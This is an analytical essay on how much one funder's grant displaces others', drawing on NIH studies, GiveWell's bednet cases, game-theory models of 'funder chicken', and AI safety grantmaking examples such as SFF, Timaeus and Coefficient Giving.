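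The other source may have been the NIH itself. *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications* covers first-time applicants for the NIH's standard research grant whose initial proposals failed. If reviewers had rated the proposal highly enough to discuss it, 81% of applicants resubmitted it, and about 54% eventually won funding for it. So the NIH funded many of these near misses later, without a second funder.

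Similar publication records are also weak evidence that the losers found replacement money. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) compared winners and rejected finalists who applied to the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016, excluding rejected finalists known to have won a similar award elsewhere. The winners later received significantly more research income, but did not publish significantly more or, overall, get more citations, although women who won were cited more than women who lost. If more money made so little difference to publications there, Jacob and Lefgren's losers could have published nearly as much as the winners without replacing the whole grant.

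The British study also counted replacements directly. Of 451 finalists whom the council rejected, 45 (10%) won an early-career award from another funder. The true proportion could be much higher, because the researchers had no data from the Wellcome Trust or the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which run competing schemes. The count also leaves out ordinary project grants.

Studying cuts to whole fields avoids the problem of comparing winners with losers. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, uses payment records from 22 US universities between 2001 and 2017, covering about 18,000 people. It compares researchers in narrow fields where federal funding temporarily fell by at least 40% with others who never faced such a cut. The affected researchers' total funding fell by 14%. In fields that received any private funding, their private funding rose by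 29%.

The displacement rate implied by these percentages depends on what share of the researchers' funding was private at the start. Suppose a researcher has $90,000 of federal money and $10,000 of private money. If private money rises 29%, or $2,900, and total funding falls 14%, or $14,000, then federal funding has dropped by $16,900. Private funders have replaced about 17% of that loss. With $50,000 from each source, the same percentages imply that they replaced about 51%.

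The private money also paid for different work. After a cut, researchers published about 15% less, with the largest losses in basic and highly cited research, while their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled. Babina and colleagues think this is because companies want to own the results they pay for. A safety lab that replaces a foundation grant with a contract from an AI company might keep its budget but drop the research the foundation wanted. In that case, counting only dollars would overstate how replaceable the grant was.

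### The American cuts of 2025

In 2025 the US government terminated or froze more than 3,800 grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), with about $3 billion still unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*. This was an unusual chance to see whether foundations would replace public money, but nobody seems to have published what share they replaced.

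Some foundations responded to the loss of federal science funding with grants of their own. In Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026), the Moore Foundation describes setting aside $55 million for about 400 postdoctoral researchers. The Simons Foundation put $45 million into hiring 55 junior faculty in New York and added $33.7 million to two other programmes. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement gave $800,000 to 11 scientists whose funding had stopped or been delayed.

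These amounts come to about $135 million, less than 5% of the $3 billion. These foundations replaced an even smaller share of the loss, since much of the money went to people who had not lost a grant. Other foundations also gave money. The Spencer Foundation's *Rapid Response Bridge Funding Program* (2025), run with three partners, offered grants to education researchers whose NSF funding had been cancelled.

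Most of the known recoveries came through the government. Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees by the news site STAT. After the initial cuts, 35% had all their funding restored, 26% had some restored and 27% had none. The NIH also gave universities $27.17 billion in the year to September 2025, more than the year before (Wall Street Journal, 2026), so some researchers who lost one NIH grant may have won another.

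Foundations replaced little of the lost funding, but this is weak evidence about what happens to a small grant. Foundations and other nonprofits supplied only about 15% of US university and nonprofit research funding in 2023, so they could not have covered a loss on this scale. Harvey Fineberg, the Moore Foundation's retired president, said they could "fill gaps, not gulfs". In AI safety, smaller funders would face the same limit if Coefficient Giving withdrew. But Coefficient Giving could easily replace a $50,000 gift from an individual donor, so *d* may be much higher for that gift than for a large Coefficient Giving grant.

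Researchers could still measure replacement directly. UC San Diego's *National Institutes of Health Grant Terminations Disproportionately Impact Minority Scientists* (2026) surveyed 941 scientists whose grants the NIH had terminated. Its published findings cover who lost funding and why. In a follow-up survey, researchers could ask the same people how much money they had since received, from whom, and whether it paid for the original project.

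### Bednet campaigns that AMF did not fund

GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) tries to find out whether other funders paid for five bednet campaigns that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) had considered in 2012 and 2013 but did not fund. GiveWell staff asked AMF and two malaria specialists what had happened next, and checked the answers against Global Fund reports where they could.

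| Campaign | Nets AMF considered | Delay | Who paid instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.5–1.8 million | About two months | The World Bank, or the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative |
| Senegal | 600,000 | About six months | The US President's Malaria Initiative |
| Sierra Leone | Over 3 million | Six to nine months | The Global Fund and several others |
| Togo | 500,000 | At least 18 months | The Red Cross and the United Nations Foundation |
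| Cameroon | 2–12 million | About three years | The Global Fund and the government, in a campaign planned for mid-2016 |

Other funders eventually paid, or promised to pay, in all five countries, which would suggest full displacement if the delays didn't matter. They matter because old nets wear out while people wait for new ones. Cameroon had a surge of malaria in 2015, which one of the specialists blamed on decaying nets, and Sierra Leone's late campaign took place during an Ebola outbreak. GiveWell reasoned that if AMF were merely displacing other funders, those funders would have committed money soon after AMF withdrew, which clearly happened only in Nigeria.

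The delays give a rough displacement rate if we assume that countries replace nets every three years and that each month of delay is a month without protection. In Senegal, AMF's money would have added six months of protection out of 36, so *d* would be about 0.83. The average *d* across the five countries is about 0.6, the same rate that GiveWell's 2018 guess for AMF implies.

The agreement may be a coincidence, because leaving out Cameroon, the least certain case, raises the average to almost 0.8. A Global Fund report recorded about eight million nets distributed in Cameroon in 2011, so the next campaign may not have been due until 2014. GiveWell also had not established that a lack of money caused the delays. If a campaign was late for some other reason, AMF's money would have added less protection, and *d* would be higher.

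### What could be measured in AI safety

The only evidence for AI safety itself is anecdotal. The blogger Scott Alexander, who runs the small-grants programme ACX Grants, gave one example in a post quoted on the wiki page *Long Term Future Fund*. The fund offered to pay for every good AI-related proposal that ACX Grants received. If ACX Grants had paid for those proposals instead, its money would have displaced the fund's almost completely. But the offer covered only one programme and proposals that the fund already liked, so we cannot use it to estimate the rate of displacement across the field.

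The fund's records could help to supply one. *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly accepted or rejected over six months, with the details fictionalised to protect applicants. The fund had earlier listed projects very close to its bar that it could not afford. Someone with access to the real applications could trace what each applicant later raised and compare those narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected, much as the lottery researchers did.

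Suppose a fund gave $50,000 to each of 40 applicants just above its bar and nothing to 40 just below it. Over the next two years, the successful applicants raised an average of $30,000 from other funders, and the rejected ones raised an average of $55,000. The $25,000 difference is half of the original grant, so *d* = 0.5.

The comparison would need to exclude later grants from the same fund, because many NIH applicants succeed on a second attempt. It would also need the date of each payment, since a researcher who gets a replacement grant after a year may already have taken another job.

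The estimate of *d* also depends on why applicants were rejected. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, points out that other funders sometimes have a good reason for not supporting a well-known project. If several funders know about the same problem with an applicant, that applicant will raise little money, even if those funders would readily replace each other's grants to other people. Including such applicants would make *d* look too low. Projects that a fund wanted to support but could not afford would be a fairer comparison.

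The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could produce a narrower estimate from data it already holds. For each S-process round, it has the evaluators' valuations of the projects and each funder's statement of how much it values deferring to each evaluator. Rerunning the software without one funder's budget would show how much more the others would have given to each project. The estimate would cover only money within that round, so it would miss cases where a lab received an SFF grant and then asked Coefficient Giving for less.

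## Holding back so that another funder pays

When two funders would each pay for the same lab, each does better if the other one pays. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) illustrates this with two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to pay, she can give nothing and spend her money elsewhere, since the charity will get what it needs anyway. Bob can do the same if he learns that Alice plans to pay, so each has a reason to keep quiet and wait. GiveWell thought the best outcome would be for both to be honest and pay half.

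### The giver's dilemma as a game

Suppose a lab needs $100,000 for a project, and funders A and B each have $100,000 to spend. Both value the project at 10. Each also has a second choice that costs $100,000 and is worth 6 to that funder and nothing to the other. If both pay for the lab, they split the cost, and each spends its remaining $50,000 on half of its second choice, which adds 3.

| | B pays | B holds back |
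|---|---|---|
| A pays | 13 each | A gets 10, B gets 16 |
| A holds back | A gets 16, B gets 10 | 6 each |

A does better by holding back if it expects B to pay (16 rather than 13), and by paying if it expects B to hold back (10 rather than 6). Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. It has two stable outcomes in which one funder pays for everything, and each funder prefers the one in which the other pays.

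There is also an equilibrium in which both funders choose at random. If B pays with probability *p*, A can expect 10 + 3*p* from paying and 6 + 10*p* from holding back. These are equal when *p* = 4/7. If both funders pay with that probability, both hold back (3/7)², or about 18%, of the time, and the project goes unfunded even though either would have paid for it alone. Each funder gets about 11.7 on average, compared with 13 if they agreed to split.

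EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination* describes how this failure can happen when two donors share a favourite charity but disagree about the next best one. Each gives to its second choice straight away, assuming the other will fund the favourite, which then gets nothing.

The risk is higher if the funders can't adjust their grants afterwards. Suppose the lab receives $200,000 when both pay, and the second $100,000 does no good. Paying is then worth 10 whatever the other funder does, so each pays only 40% of the time. The lab gets nothing 36% of the time and twice what it needs 16% of the time.

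Funders also hold back more when their second choices are better. If each second choice is worth 9, each funder pays for the lab only 18% of the time, and the lab goes unfunded 67% of the time. If each is worth 12, each funder does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Both therefore hold back and end up with 12, although splitting the cost would have given them 16 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the funders need a binding agreement to avoid it.

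### How agreement, timing and repetition change the game

The funders conflict because they disagree about their second choices. If each values the other's second choice at 3 instead of nothing, each pays for the lab with probability 8/11, and the chance that nobody pays falls from 18% to 7%. If each values it at the full 6, neither gains by holding back, and the lab always gets its money. Michelle Hutchinson argued similarly in a comment on GiveWell's post that if Alice and Bob trusted each other's judgement, they wouldn't mind which of them paid and could look for the next best charity together.

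It also matters who commits first. If A irrevocably commits its $100,000 to its second choice and tells B, B's best response is to pay for the lab alone. A then gets 16 and B gets 10, so each funder would like to be the first to commit its money elsewhere. A can also use an early commitment to share the cost. If A gives the lab $50,000 and makes clear that it will give no more, B gets 13 by paying the rest. B would get only 11 by giving the lab nothing, even if a half-funded lab were worth 5.

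In 2014 Good Ventures was giving slightly more to GiveWell's recommended charities than GiveWell expected from all individual donors combined. It could have waited until the end of the giving season and topped up each charity to its target. Individual donors would then have had no effect on how much each charity received, and would have had a reason to wait too. Good Ventures instead announced its grants before the season began. GiveWell also avoided frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, and planned to tell donors only when a charity seemed sure to raise as much as it could use well.

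That year a donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. GiveWell wanted the charity to raise $6.3 million in total, while the donor wanted it to have up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had made full use of the information, it would have recommended $1 million less from others, and the donor's honesty would have cancelled the whole effect of the gift. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, the charity would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between $6.3 million and $7.3 million, at $6.8 million, which makes the displacement rate 0.5.

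Funders who deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to share costs. Suppose A and B agree to split the cost of every lab they both like, and to go back to choosing at random if either ever holds back. A funder that holds back gains 3 in that round but loses about 1.3 in every later one. Splitting is the better policy for both if, after each round, there is at least a 70% chance of another.

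This threat only works if B can tell that A held back to save money, and not because A thought the lab was doing weak work. Stubbornness can also help a funder when the situation repeats. If A never pays for a lab that B likes, B's best response is to pay every time.

Often both funders can wait to see who gives in. Suppose the project loses half a unit of value for every month it goes without money, and either funder can pay the full cost at any time. The one who pays ends up 6 units worse off than the other, so waiting another month is worthwhile if there is at least a one in twelve chance that the other will pay during it. In equilibrium, each funder pays with that probability in any given month. If neither has paid after eight months, the project is worth only 6, no more than a second choice, and both give up on it. This happens roughly a quarter of the time. On average, each funder gets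 10, the same as if it had paid on the first day.

### "Funder chicken" in AI safety

People who raise money for AI safety complain about this behaviour. Manifund (2026) calls it "funder chicken" when funders wait for each other to preserve their own capital, and contrasts them with venture capitalists, who race to back promising companies. Investors who move first get a larger share of the profits, while a donor who moves first mostly saves other donors money. The complaint is plausible, but Manifund doesn't name any funder that waited or any project that suffered. Manifund makes small, fast grants itself, so it has an interest in the argument.

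Funders may also wait because they are afraid to go first. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* (2020) describes ordinary foundations that refuse to commit until another foundation has. They worry about backing an unproven group or looking foolish if nobody joins them. To an applicant, they look much like funders hoping someone else will pay, but a first grant leads the cautious foundations to give more and the other funders to give less. A small donor who could make the first grant would want to know which kind of funder is waiting.

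The most specific claim comes from a commenter on Manifund's post, who recalled reading, probably in an account by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, that evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are less likely to fund a project if they expect Coefficient Giving to fund it. Mowshowitz has evaluated applications in several SFF rounds.

That account supports a somewhat weaker claim. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi (2024) describes giving more weight to organisations that other funders would find hard to understand, and less to large grants for well-known ones. The main example was METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. METR had admirers outside the usual AI safety funders, and its budget was outgrowing SFF's. Zvi still valued small grants to METR as endorsements, but wanted to save larger sums for groups that would struggle to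 raise the money elsewhere. Zvi also gave low priority to training programmes, partly because other funders were likely to favour them. Zvi doesn't name Coefficient Giving in the post.

The formula for displaced grants supports this choice when *d* is high for METR and low for an obscure group. If another funder pays for METR, holding back does no harm, and the obscure group gets money it would otherwise have lacked. The danger is that the other funders reason the same way about SFF. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) tells donors that always insisting on being a "funder of last resort" amounts to defecting on the others. A donor can give some preference to neglected projects without requiring that every project be in trouble first.

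Since 2026, leaving projects for Coefficient Giving to fund has also made less sense for SFF as a whole, because Moskovitz now funds both. Part of the money an SFF evaluator saves this way is Moskovitz's, and he will also be paying for the project through Coefficient Giving.

Evaluators within a single SFF round can also hold back in the hope that another will pay. The software has them take turns, and on each turn an evaluator gives $1,000 to the project they value most at that point. Suppose two evaluators control $100,000 each, and both think most highly of a lab that needs $100,000. If both rank it first, each pays $50,000. If one falsely ranks a different project first, the other pays the full $100,000. If both do this, their money runs out before the lab gets anything.

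Oliver Habryka, who helped to build the S-process and now runs Lightcone Commons, acknowledges the problem in Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. His remedy is for funders to commit their money last, after reading the evaluators' reasoning and seeing which grants another $1 million would produce. They can then give less through any evaluator who seems to be gaming the system. This works only if funders notice the gaming, which may be difficult when an evaluator has over a hundred applications to rank and little time to explain each judgement.

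The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists several 2026 grants that Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz funded jointly, including $221,000 and $328,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and $340,000 and $156,000 for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Because the software sets both funders' contributions at once, neither can wait for the other to pay first.

Some apparent games of chicken between funders may just be slow administration. Manifund's *Find funding fast* says that some AI safety funders confirm grants within days while others take months. SFF closed applications for its 2026 main round on April 22 and published its recommendations on September 30, according to Manifund's funder bulletin. SFF blamed part of the delay on confusion over its process. An applicant who hears nothing for five months can't easily tell whether a funder is waiting for someone else to pay or is still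 reviewing applications.

### What applicants hide and what refusals suggest

If funders hold back when someone else is paying, applicants have a reason to hide their other offers. Suppose a lab needs $100,000 for its main project and could make good use of another $50,000. Funder A has offered it $50,000. If the lab tells funder B about this offer, B will pay only the remaining $50,000, and the lab gets $100,000. If the lab says nothing until B has committed the full $100,000, it gets $150,000. The lab can do this without lying, by waiting to accept A's offer until B has decided.

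Applicants can also gain by making their best work look short of money. Suppose a lab has $100,000 in savings and wants to run a $50,000 workshop that funders find dull. If it keeps the savings for its main research, it will probably have to cancel the workshop. If it spends them on the workshop and other minor projects first, it can tell funders that the main research is about to stop. Zvi warns that when donors look only at what one more dollar would achieve, they reward organisations for putting their most valuable work at risk, and punish those that protect that work or keep their costs low.

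Honest applicants lose time instead. Nonprofit AF describes a charity trying to persuade three foundations at once. The first might match the second, and the second will join only if the third commits. Many foundations also want a track record, which a new group can't build until somebody funds it. A lab with savings can survive a year of waiting, but a researcher between jobs may have to give up.

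Holding back also makes it harder for funders to learn from each other's decisions. Suppose B thinks a lab has an 80% chance of being good, which would make it worth 10, and a 20% chance of being worthless. B then hears that A has turned the lab down. A always rejects bad labs, but also rejects 40% of good ones in the hope that someone else will pay. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the lab is good falls to 62%, so its expected value is 6.2. If B's second choice is worth 6, B should still fund the lab.

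But B may not know how often A holds back. If B assumes that A turns down only 10% of good labs, the same refusal lowers B's estimate of the chance that the lab is good to 29%, and B rejects the lab. Even if B has the right figure of 40%, a second refusal from a similar funder would lower the estimate to 39%, which is also too low. Two funders trying to save money can therefore lead a third to reject a good lab.

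Zvi advises donors to give where they have local knowledge, partly because of this problem. The obvious opportunities have probably found money already, and the well-known ones that remain are those other donors passed over. But if a donor knows that other funders never heard of a project, their absence isn't a bad sign. Funders could help by telling each other why they said no. A funder who said "We like this lab but expect you to pay for it" would remove the bad signal, but would also reveal that it was holding back.

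### What an early grant bought Timaeus

Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training, began as a plan for a six-month project. Its first funding was $143,000 in August 2023 from Manifund's regrantors, people who get a budget from Manifund to spend at their own discretion. SFF gave it $455,000 that autumn. Coefficient Giving gave it grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation that got $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

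Manifund estimates what its grant would have earned if Timaeus had been a company. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. That gives a 53-fold return, which would make the original $143,000 worth $7.6 million. The calculation treats each year's donations as a single funding round and assumes that donors receive the same share of the project every year.

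Even on those terms, 53 is too high. If each year's donors received a tenth of the project, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have diluted the first donors' stake and reduced their return to about 39-fold. Timaeus is also unusually successful, and Manifund thinks it could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. Manifund's regranting programme has had a total budget of $5.2 million. If all its other grants had achieved nothing, the programme would have returned about 1.5 times its cost.

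The larger problem is that the calculation ignores what other funders would have done. Suppose Timaeus's later work is worth $32 million. The expected value of Manifund's grant is then $32 million multiplied by the chance that Timaeus would never have started without Manifund. That equals $7.6 million only if the chance was about 24%. If the chance was 5%, the grant was worth $1.6 million, or 11 times its cost, plus the value of any time it saved.

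The available evidence suggests that the chance was small. Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, told Manifund that its early support meant the group "could start months earlier than we otherwise would have", which implies that it would have started anyway. SFF's grant a few months later also suggests this, though Manifund may have helped bring that grant about. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* argues that early grants like this one give new projects some runway and send a strong signal to other funders.

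The $32 million is also what Coefficient Giving paid, which may be more or less than the work is worth. Coefficient Giving would presumably have spent the money on something else. If that was 90% as good, moving the money to Timaeus gained only $3.2 million in value, and the return falls from 53-fold to about fivefold.

Manifund's grant more clearly helped the research start sooner. Suppose another funder would have paid the same $143,000 three months later. The grant then added no money overall, but the research still began three months earlier.

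The value of those months depends on whether the lab's later growth also comes sooner. A lab might spend $25,000 a month at first and $500,000 a month three years later. If starting early brings every later stage forward by three months, the lab gains three months of work at its larger size, which would cost $1.5 million. If the large grants would arrive on the same dates either way, it gains only three months of work at its original size, which would cost $75,000.

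Manifund says three months could be decisive because, in the scenario *AI 2040*, the leading AI company has only a three-month lead when it fully automates AI research. But three months saved in 2023 help then only if the lab is still three months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

### Spending before the Anthropic money arrives

Today's funders can also hold back in the hope that future donors will pay. The largest group of likely new donors works at Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which came to about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Other employees have pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match some of those gifts.

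Anthropic has gone public, but employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait some months before they can sell their shares, and donors then need time to choose grants. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and much of the money may go to other causes. Even so, if 1% of the $37.8 billion went to AI safety each year, that would add about $378 million a year, a fifth of the total funding that Manifund's bulletin forecasts for the field in 2026.

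A donor deciding whether to wait should compare the best project that lacks money today with the best one that will lack money later. Suppose today's best project produces 10 units of value per dollar. If the expected new money arrives within two years, it will fund most of the good projects, and the best one left will produce only 4. If it doesn't arrive, the best one left will produce 12, because labs will have expanded in expectation of it.

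The FTX Future Fund started making large grants in early 2022 and stopped that November, when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. People who had left jobs to start new projects then had to compete for much less money.

If the donor's savings would grow by 20% over the two years, giving now is better as long as the new money has at least a 46% chance of arriving. At an 80% chance, a dollar saved is worth about 6.7, compared with 10 for a dollar spent today.

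Saving is even less attractive if the donor's wealth is in AI shares, because a reserve is good insurance only if it holds its value when those shares fall. The Next Web notes that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate giving all depend on the same few companies. Suppose the donor's shares rise by 40% if the new money arrives and fall by half if it doesn't. A dollar saved is then worth 5.6 in the first case and 6 in the second, so giving now is better whatever the odds.

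Some work could become more valuable as the new money approaches. Zvi gave training programmes a low priority in 2025, but accepted that money from OpenAI and Anthropic employees would strengthen the case for enlarging the pool of people to fund. New organisations may take a year or more to hire staff and show results. A donor who funds them now could give later donors something worth expanding, as Manifund's regrantors did for Coefficient Giving.

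The case for waiting is better when the new donors are unlikely to pay for the work at all. A group that scrutinises Anthropic may not want money from the company's employees. The Astralis Foundation already refuses money from major AI companies and their staff, according to Manifund. Donors also cannot give political campaigns the money they have placed in charitable accounts. The best such projects will still need money after the new donors arrive, so a dollar saved for them should keep more of its value. Waiting also makes sense for a donor who has found nothing good to fund and expects to know more in a year.

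An existing funder can support an established lab just until the new donors are ready, if they would probably support it too. If the lab costs $50,000 a month and the new donors will probably decide within nine months, a grant of $450,000 keeps it running until then. A three-year grant would cost $1.8 million, and most of the extra $1.35 million would displace the new donors' money. The funder could keep that $1.35 million in reserve, held in something other than AI shares, in case the new donors never give.

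## Funding whatever gap the others leave

The phrase "funder of last resort" can describe two different policies. Under a top-up policy, a funder chooses its grantees, sets a funding target for each, and pays whatever other funders have not. Under the second policy, a funder looks for worthwhile projects that nobody else will support. A donation to a lab that has a top-up funder usually adds nothing to the lab's budget, while a donation to a project that the large funders avoid usually adds the full amount.

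### How topping up cancels other gifts

Suppose funder B wants a lab to have a total of *T*, and other funders have given *O*. B gives *T* − *O*, as long as that is more than zero, so the lab ends up with *T* whatever the others gave. If funder A gives another dollar, *O* rises by a dollar and B's grant falls by a dollar, so *d* = 1. The only effect of A's dollar is to leave B with another dollar to use elsewhere, so A's dollar is worth *w*.

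This holds until the other gifts reach the target. If *T* is $100,000 and others have given $30,000, B plans to give $70,000. A grant of $20,000 from A cuts B's gift to $50,000. If A instead gives $90,000, B gives nothing and the lab ends up with $120,000, so A has displaced $70,000 of B's money and *d* is about 0.78. A's last $20,000 does add to the lab's total, but it pays for work that B thought not worth funding.

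If two funders each fill whatever gap the other leaves, the one with the higher target pays for everything. Say A's target for the lab is $100,000 and B's is $150,000. If A gives anything, B brings the total up to $150,000. That is more than A wanted the lab to have, so A cuts its grant until it gives nothing and B gives the full $150,000. If their targets are equal, any split that reaches the target satisfies both, and each has a reason to wait for the other.

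Topping up still appeals to B because the lab gets exactly what B thinks it should have, and B never pays for more than that. GiveWell could have had the same advantage in 2014 if Good Ventures had given last.

GiveWell objected partly because Good Ventures supported several charities at once. Suppose a donor gives $1,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation because they prefer bednets to deworming. Good Ventures then gives the foundation $1,000 less and has $1,000 more for a deworming charity. Whichever charity the donor picks, they are in effect supporting GiveWell's overall allocation. GiveWell expected donors to respond by waiting, and possibly by giving less and reporting less of what they gave.

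Good Ventures instead committed early, based on a forecast of what individuals would give. Suppose a charity's target is $1 million and the forecast is $400,000, so Good Ventures commits $600,000. If someone unexpectedly gives another $50,000, the charity gets $50,000 more, and *d* is zero. But if individuals give only $300,000, the charity ends up $100,000 short of its target.

A gift this year could still raise next year's forecast and so reduce next year's grant. GiveWell thought this effect would be weak, because its forecasts were rough, circumstances changed a lot from year to year, and it tended to recommend round numbers.

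The economist Nageeb Ali thought donors might take a couple of years to notice such offsetting, and warned GiveWell that they might then move to less effective charities. Ali noted that people in laboratory experiments also take time to respond to a change in incentives, but gradually approach the behaviour that theory predicts.

Suppose individuals give $400,000 towards a recommended charity's $1 million target, and Good Ventures spends the money this frees on work that does 6 units of good per dollar. Once the donors realize that Good Ventures will fill any gap they leave, they give their $400,000 to charities that do 1 unit of good per dollar, and Good Ventures pays the full $1 million. The other $400,000 now does a sixth as much good as before, but the charities' accounts would not show the loss because the recommended charity still reaches its target.

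Ali's conversation with GiveWell also covered a partial top-up. Good Ventures would pay half of a charity's gap at the start, wait for individuals to give, and then pay half of what remained. If the gap was $1 million and individuals gave $300,000, Good Ventures would give $500,000 and then $100,000, and the charity would receive $900,000 in total. If individuals gave another $20,000, Good Ventures' second payment would fall by $10,000, so *d* = 0.5.

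Alternatively, Good Ventures could guarantee that the charity would get at least 80% of what it needed. After an initial $500,000 from Good Ventures, the first $300,000 from individuals would be fully displaced, and anything beyond that would not be displaced. A donor who gave early could not tell whether their gift would be displaced.

### The $200,000 from SFF

The best-documented dispute over topping up in AI safety concerns a project that applied to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). While the two were discussing the application in late 2022 and early 2023, the project received $200,000 in speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). These are quick grants that selected individuals make from budgets SFF gives them. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the lower of the project's budget scenarios, minus the $200,000.

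Someone involved in the project gave this account anonymously in 2024, correcting an earlier public complaint that Open Philanthropy had promised a grant and then cut it when SFF's money appeared. Open Philanthropy had broken no promise. The person who complained had misunderstood the order of events, and apologised.

The person involved understood why Open Philanthropy would want to pay less than it would have alone, but still objected that it had subtracted SFF's whole contribution without talking to SFF. Open Philanthropy now had an extra $200,000 for its own priorities, and SFF had no extra money for its own.

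In the formula, *d* was 1, so SFF had in effect given $200,000 to Open Philanthropy's next-best use of the money. If SFF valued the project at 10 per dollar, it lost little if it valued Open Philanthropy's marginal grant at 9, but lost most of the value it had paid for if it valued that grant at 3.

The deduction may also have been too large. SFF's money was partly unrestricted, whereas Open Philanthropy was paying for one programme. If the project had planned to spend $80,000 of SFF's money on something else, the deduction would have forced it to drop that plan or run the programme on $80,000 less than the lower budget. The person involved regretted not making this clear to Open Philanthropy, but didn't know whether it would have changed the decision.

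An Open Philanthropy employee replied to the original complaint. They said they could not identify the project, but agreed that it was generally bad to offset another grantmaker's money in full after agreeing to fund something. That principle doesn't settle this case, because SFF's money arrived before any agreement. A funder could follow the principle and still subtract every dollar that an applicant had raised before the agreement.

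Others defended the practice. A project may be good with $100,000 and worse with $200,000, perhaps because it hires faster than it can manage. Suppose the first $100,000 produces 10 units of value per dollar and the second produces −2 per dollar. If B has offered $100,000 and SFF adds another $100,000, B's money makes the project worse. B should then withdraw it, even if it has no better use for the money.

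One researcher described a case that fits this defence well. Open Philanthropy had approved a grant for a fixed period of work. When the researcher received a smaller grant from someone else, Open Philanthropy paid the difference. The researcher thought this extremely reasonable, since more money would have raised their salary without producing more research.

The defence fits the $200,000 case less well. The project's team had drawn up both a larger and a smaller budget, so they evidently thought they could use more money. Open Philanthropy may have judged that the larger plan fell below its bar for funding, but SFF could reasonably have disagreed. If SFF had waited until Open Philanthropy committed to the smaller budget, SFF's $200,000 could have gone towards the larger one.

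Topping up is therefore hardest on funders who move quickly. Speculation grants are meant to reach projects before a slower process finishes, but a larger funder that is still deciding can subtract the full amount from its own grant. The $200,000 may still have gained the project some time, as Manifund's early grant did for Timaeus. But if speculation grantors expect this, they have a reason to avoid projects Open Philanthropy might like, and applicants have a reason not to disclose what they have raised. Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated grants for SFF, thought a funder could fairly reduce its grant somewhat in such cases, but not by the full amount.

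### Projects the largest funder won't support

Displacement should be much lower where the largest funder has decided not to give. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It said working in so many areas had stretched it too thin, and that it hoped other donors would take over some of the work.

Good Ventures did not name the areas, so the table combines what people reported in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) with a list that an SFF evaluator compiled later that year. It leaves out areas unrelated to AI, such as the welfare of wild animals and farmed shrimp.

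| Area | Position in 2024 | Position since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally) | Left | Open to recommendations |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Closed to many groups | Considers a wider range, case by case |
| Big-picture research on the long-term future | Partly closed | Considers some, case by case |
| The rationality community, including the forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Left | No change announced in the October update |
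| Outreach to high-school students | Left | No change announced in the October update |

A donor who relied on the 2024 list today would therefore be wrong about several areas. Good Ventures' total giving has also grown. Moskovitz has spoken of "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories", according to a comment under *Eric Dalva's Quick takes*.

Some of Moskovitz's money may now reach the remaining areas through SFF and Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons belongs to the organisation behind LessWrong, which lost Good Ventures' support in 2024. No funder on the platform can block another's grant, but each can restrict where its own money goes, so Moskovitz won't necessarily fund everything the platform supports.

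Other gaps would remain even if Good Ventures had no preferences. Foundations cannot give to political campaigns. Some think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear influenced by an American funder, and some groups don't want any single donor to dominate their budget.

Displacement in these areas is low but not zero, because other donors look for the same gaps. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that another foundation, The Navigation Fund, had agreed to sustain its insect welfare work through 2026. Rethink Priorities' other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding, and its work on digital minds had raised some money but no long-term commitments. A donor offering to fund the insect work might have displaced The Navigation Fund, while a donor to the other projects would probably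 have displaced very little.

Right-of-centre AI policy may be more like the insect work. An Open Philanthropy employee said in 2024 that good proposals in this area were scarcer than money, and that the organisation had consistently found other donors for them. If so, a new donor to a well-known conservative think tank would mostly have freed another donor's money. Habryka disputed the employee's account, arguing that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do the work. If he was right, a donor with better contacts could have found projects that other donors would not have funded.

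### Where the "2 to 5 times" figure comes from

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says it believes it can typically recommend opportunities to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. People who advise new donors sometimes use this estimate to quantify the advantage of filling these gaps.

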